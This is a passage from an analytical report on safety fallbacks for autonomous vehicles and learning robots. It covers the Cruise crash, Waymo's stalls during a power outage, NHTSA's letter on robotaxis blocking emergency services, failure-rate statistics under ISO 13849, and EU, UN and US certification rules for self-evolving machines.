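Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a collision until the software has located every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone under the car. He also recommends a brief wait for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. At the invented risk of 0.01% a minute, waiting ten seconds in the lane would have added a less than 0.002% risk of another crash. The chance of harm from moving was far higher than the software's choice implied, because a person was under the car.

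The first impact is more disputed. Exponent calculated that to avoid it, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane, and considered the collision possibly unavoidable. Koopman argues that the car had earlier warnings, because it had tracked her as she stopped in the next lane, in danger from the Nissan. The car had also sped up while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

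Cruise commissioned the investigation and removed confidential parts of Exponent's analysis before publication. Koopman advises readers to assume that the report presents the company as favourably as possible. Even so, the report severely criticises Cruise's disclosures. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging but did not mention it, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, saying, among other reasons, that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement.

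### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

Before the crash, Cruise had faced public criticism because its stranded cars blocked traffic. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly after a collision. If he is right, an attempt to keep stopped cars from blocking traffic made another kind of harm more likely.

That side effect can become large, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Fortune (2025). Cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped during rides, and videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

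Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up. Waymo acknowledged that the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

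A queue of this kind grows quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises requests to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes for an answer. Each car is following a rule that would delay it by only a few seconds on an ordinary day.

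Waymo then told its fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Pulling over also depends on how many cars do it at once. Kröger and Brettin warn that the roadside may not have enough room when several vehicles in a fleet need it together.

A driverless car that waits at a junction for confirmation blocks the street for the people behind it. ISO's standard may not cover this, because a temporary stop does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre while the system can still drive within its permitted conditions.

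The figure of 7,000 crossings does not measure how serious the disruption was, which depends on how many cars stopped, how long each stood there, and how many other vehicles it held up. It also depends on the baseline, because a stopped robotaxi looks harmless compared with a crash, but not compared with a human driver who would have crossed the junction.

### In the way of ambulances and fire engines

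On 8 July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) says it had documented multiple cases over several months in which driverless cars blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

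The letter gives no number of incidents and names no company, so readers cannot tell from it how common the problem is or whether some fleets cause it more often than others. NHTSA rejected the defence that such incidents are rare. It said it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It set no specific penalties, but said it would continue to use its enforcement powers.

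Stopping more often would solve only part of the problem, because a car that is blocking a fire engine needs to move. If developers make their cars stop whenever they detect flashing lights, fewer will drive into emergency scenes, but more may stop in front of an ambulance. The car has to work out where the emergency vehicle is going and whether there is room to let it pass.

NHTSA calls the inability to do this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that a system can be inadequate even when no part of it has failed. Koopman uses the same idea to explain the Cruise crash. A fallback that starts only when the software detects a fault would not help in such cases.

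### Is stopping safer than driving on?

Developers can reply that when the software is uncertain, a cautious stop is usually better than driving on. Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation checks out of an abundance of caution. The argument is strongest on slow streets, where approaching drivers have time to react and a collision with a stopped car involves relatively little energy. The Cruise crash also supports it, because the car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had stayed still. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the impact and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was.

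To test the claim more generally, researchers would need to compare crashes among cars that stopped with crashes among cars that drove on under similar uncertainty. A low crash rate for a whole fleet would not be enough, because most of its miles involve neither choice. It would also leave out patients harmed by an ambulance's late arrival.

In response to the power cut, Waymo planned a software update to let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reported. This should leave fewer streets blocked, but the cars may also cross with fewer human checks. Comparing crash and delay figures for dark junctions before and after the update would show whether the change was worthwhile.

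### A backup policy for each place

The Cruise and Waymo cars were deployed driving systems, not agents exploring on the road. An agent that explored in traffic would probably need its backup policy more often, because it would propose more actions that a safety filter had to reject.

A driverless car that repeatedly stops in front of other people could have a perfect record if its designer counted only collisions. The filter's proof would still hold, because it requires only that the car can remain in its resting state without breaking a stated limit. Whether a stopped car meets that requirement should depend on where it is, since a parking bay is a reasonable resting state but a motorway lane, a railway crossing or a fire station exit is not.

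The backup policy therefore has to choose where to stop. On a motorway, it might steer for the shoulder if the sensors and steering still work, and brake in lane only if they do not. At a junction, it might finish crossing before it stops. After a collision, it should keep the car still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath, unless staying there is clearly more dangerous.

To compare these options, a designer would have to add the harm to others, including delays to ambulances, to the crash risk H. The tests should also cover a whole fleet stopping at once, since a policy that works for one car may fail when hundreds need the same kerb or the same remote staff.

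On some roads, an automated car may have no acceptable way to stop. Kröger and Brettin suggest that the car should stay off such roads, even if it can drive there well when nothing goes wrong. This could rule out a long tunnel without a shoulder or a narrow street that fire engines regularly use. Lim and colleagues' aircraft planner applied the same principle by accepting only destinations where the aircraft could circle safely.

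## What must be shown before a learning machine may work among people?

A robot arm that seats 95% of its housings correctly may still injure people, and the success rate doesn't show how often. In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with this risk, engineers assess the parts that prevent injury separately from the parts that do the job. For an arm, the safety parts might be a laser scanner, a safety controller and the brakes. A scanner failure is dangerous if the scanner no longer detects people, but not if it stops the arm for no reason.

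The standard ISO 13849-1 sorts safety systems into five performance levels, according to how often they may fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The level a machine needs depends on how badly it could injure someone, how often people come near it, and whether they could get out of the way. A machine that could seriously injure people who are often nearby needs level d if they could usually get out of the way, and level e if they hardly could.

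Engineers can show by calculation that a controller meets level d. Suppose it has two channels, either of which can stop the arm, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average. The channels check each other constantly, so a fault in one stops the arm before the other is likely to fail. The remaining danger is a fault that disables both at once, such as a voltage surge. If 2% of faults do this, the controller fails dangerously 0.2 times per million hours, which is within level d. Manufacturers know from long use in many machines how often relays and processors fail, so nobody has to test the finished controller for centuries.

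### Three million hours without a failure

A learned policy has no parts list with known failure rates. Its mistakes depend on the situations it meets, so without a proof its builders have to test it as a whole. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

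$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show by testing alone that the rate of dangerous failures is below one per million hours, engineers would need about three million hours without one. This would take one robot running day and night 342 years, and 100 robots almost three and a half. If one failure occurred, the engineers would need about 4.7 million hours in total.

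Most success rates in robot learning come from a few hundred trials or fewer. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. Many of these failures are only dropped parts, but safety tests have the same limitation. Thumm and Althoff's shielded arm had no dangerous collision in 6,000 simulated training episodes, which by itself shows only that the rate was probably below one in 2,000 episodes. If an episode took a minute, that limit would equal 30,000 dangerous collisions per million hours. The shield's safety proof is much stronger evidence than the collision count, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

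Continued learning makes testing even harder, because the test hours must all come from the same policy. If 100 robots run continuously and get a new policy every week, each version collects 16,800 hours. A week without failures then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 180 per million hours. Engineers could count hours from earlier versions only if they could show that the new version is no worse in the rare situations that lead to injuries.

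### A certified controller around an uncertified learner

Engineers usually leave the learner uncertified and put a simple, certified safety controller around it. The controller might limit the arm to 1 m/s and stop it whenever the scanner detects something too close. The learner can send any movement command, but it cannot change these limits. Engineers then need a failure rate only for the scanner, controller and brakes, and that rate stays the same when the learned policy changes.

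Generative Bionics, an Italian company, is building a humanoid robot that combines artificial intelligence with independent safety-critical control and a skin that senses force, contact and nearby objects, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). Its chief executive, Daniele Pucci, distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

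Level d still leaves some risk in a large fleet. The same article gives a projection that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If 50,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, with safety systems that failed at the highest rate level d allows, the fleet would have about 100 dangerous failures a year. Many would injure nobody, because a person also has to be within reach when the failure happens.

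The arrangement works best when safety depends on a simple measurement. A laser scanner can stop an arm without identifying what is in the way. But a humanoid that picks up boxes and keeps away from people must tell the two apart, usually with a neural network. The network may overlook a crouching worker even when every chip works correctly, and the calculation for the two-channel controller doesn't cover this kind of mistake.

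Suppose someone approaches a robot five times an hour and its network misses one person in 1,000, or 5,000 people per million hours. A second network helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same miss rate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, both networks would miss the same person once in a million approaches, or five times per million hours. If a tenth of the mistakes had a shared cause, such as poor light, both would miss about one person in 10,000, or 500 per million hours.

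A designer can avoid relying on the network by letting it trigger extra stops but never cancel a stop the scanner has triggered. This gives up most of the commercial benefit, since factories want learned detectors mainly to avoid unnecessary stops.

### European law on machines that keep learning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. The 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force until then. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists no later amendment that changes this date.

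Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for six categories they must use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to make such assessments. Two of the six, listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, cover machine learning. The first is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The second is machines with such systems built in, for which the notified body must assess only those systems.

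Under the regulation, learning doesn't put a robot arm in either category if the arm only learns its paths and a conventional safety controller oversees it. If a self-evolving network decides when a person is so close that the arm must stop, the manufacturer needs a notified body to assess that network.

The regulation allows a machine to go on learning after approval, under several conditions:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
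- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on how safety software reaches decisions, and those data must be kept for a year.

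A robot arm on a motor line would be allowed to keep trying new paths inside its assessed workspace, at speeds its safety controller allows, but not to learn to shrink its own protective field. The factory might later raise the speed limit, a change the manufacturer had not planned for. If this created a hazard that required another scanner and changes to the safety controls, the regulation would class the change as a substantial modification, and the machine would need a new assessment.

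Machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt from these requirements. A company can therefore let such a robot arm explore in its laboratory, but the requirements apply if the arm explores on a production line.

### The AI Act and the meaning of "self-evolving"

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied its requirements for high-risk systems directly to some machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this in July 2026. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Learning machines can enter the market under the Machinery Regulation for up to 18 months before these requirements apply. According to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, manufacturers in principle no longer need a separate assessment under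 the AI Act.

The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Software that only automates a task or improves performance does not fulfil a safety function. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. On a plain reading, this could include a learned arm controller if nothing else would stop the arm from hitting someone. A separate safety controller may therefore simplify both the engineering and the legal position.

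The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a person detector that was trained on a million images and then frozen. Intertek (2025), a certification company, observes that most deployed models are frozen, and argues that the rule depends on what a system can do, not only on when it learns. If that reading is right, many more manufacturers will need a notified body.

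Official guidance has not settled what must be shown. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of a guide on 5 November 2026. The chapter on AI-supported safety functions was not among them, because its drafters had not fully agreed on it. The guide will not be legally binding in any case.

### United Nations rules for driverless vehicles

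The Machinery Regulation excludes ordinary road vehicles. For these, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules on fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185 (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

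Both rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules set no single pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what the Global Technical Regulation requires of manufacturers, including a safety management system; tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads; and monitoring of vehicles in service.

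A pass mark based on road tests alone would be hard to use, because a developer would need some three million hours without a fatal crash to show that its cars beat the human rate of about one per million hours. A safety case lets the developer combine proofs, simulations and road tests, but someone has to judge whether the combined evidence is sufficient. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), by the motoring federation FIA, calls the UN rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

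These rules suit learning that happens between software releases. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists monitoring, software updates and event reporting among the things manufacturers will need to support. Under the UN's older rules on software updates, manufacturers must check whether an update affects an approval and, if so, return to the authority. A manufacturer can collect data from its fleet, retrain the policy, test it and release it under these rules. A car that changed its own policy between trips would soon be running a version nobody had assessed, and it is hard to see how it could keep its approval.

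### Self-certification in the United States

The US federal government has traditionally not approved vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags rather than how a computer drives. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. States can require permits for driverless cars, as California did for Cruise. The new Global Technical Regulation doesn't change US law by itself, since each country has to adopt it through its own procedures.

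Under this approach, manufacturers can update a driving policy without federal approval, but they remain responsible if the new version is dangerous. If a car kept learning by itself, the same rule would give developers the most freedom and the public the least protection in advance.

Similarly, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has long regulated workplace robots through general duties, such as guarding machinery and keeping workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, instead of a standard specifically for robots. The US version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, although many customers and insurers expect robots to comply with it. An employer may let a robot arm keep learning, but has to keep workers safe as the arm's behaviour changes.

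| Rules | Check before use | Learning after approval |
|---|---|---|
| EU, machinery | By the manufacturer, or by a notified body for self-evolving safety systems | Allowed within assessed limits; unplanned changes that create hazards may need a new assessment |
| UN Regulation 185, vehicles | By an approval authority | Practical between software releases; changes that affect the approval go back to the authority |
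| US, vehicles | By the manufacturer, with permits in some states | No general federal duty to freeze the policy; recall if it proves unsafe |
| US, workplace robots | Mainly by the employer and installer | No general duty to freeze the policy; the employer's safety duties continue |

### Does certification block useful learning?

Manufacturers complain mainly about uncertainty and cost. Four European industry associations asked the Commission to delay the rules on self-evolving safety systems until at least 24 months after it finished interpreting them. They argued that companies could not choose a safety design without knowing what the rules covered. They dropped this request in early 2026 without giving a reason, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that ending the double assessment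 under the AI Act will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The German machine builders' association VDMA supported the change in principle, but warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution could add to the confusion.

Stopping a machine from learning can also make it less safe, because it will repeat its mistakes. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit, a data company, thinks robots need to learn from every unexpected situation and failure. iMerit would profit from this work, but the argument is reasonable. For example, a detector that has missed a worker in a reflective jacket should learn to recognise such workers.

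The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) thinks the rules are needed as they are. It opposed any delay and considers the categories clear enough. It does not see the lack of agreed technical standards as an obstacle, because authorities can accredit notified bodies by reviewing their procedures and staff and having them demonstrate their methods on test models. But an accredited body still needs a way to decide how many failures to detect a person are too many. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records concerns that existing standards cover the AI requirements only partially. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

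The complaint that certification blocks learning is weakest for machines with a separate safety controller. EU law lets their task policies change within assessed limits, and each new version doesn't need another three million hours of statistical evidence. The complaint is stronger for learned safety functions, but the main obstacle there is the lack of evidence. Changing the law to let a person detector update itself overnight would not make it easier to tell whether the detector had started missing people.

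A workable compromise is to freeze the detector while it is in use, collect the cases it gets wrong, retrain it elsewhere and test the new version before release. Testers could use the same recorded encounters for every version. To show fewer than one miss per million hours at five encounters an hour, they would need about 15 million encounters without a miss. Recording these would still take three million hours of work, but they would have to do it only once for each camera arrangement, provided they kept the recordings out of the training data.
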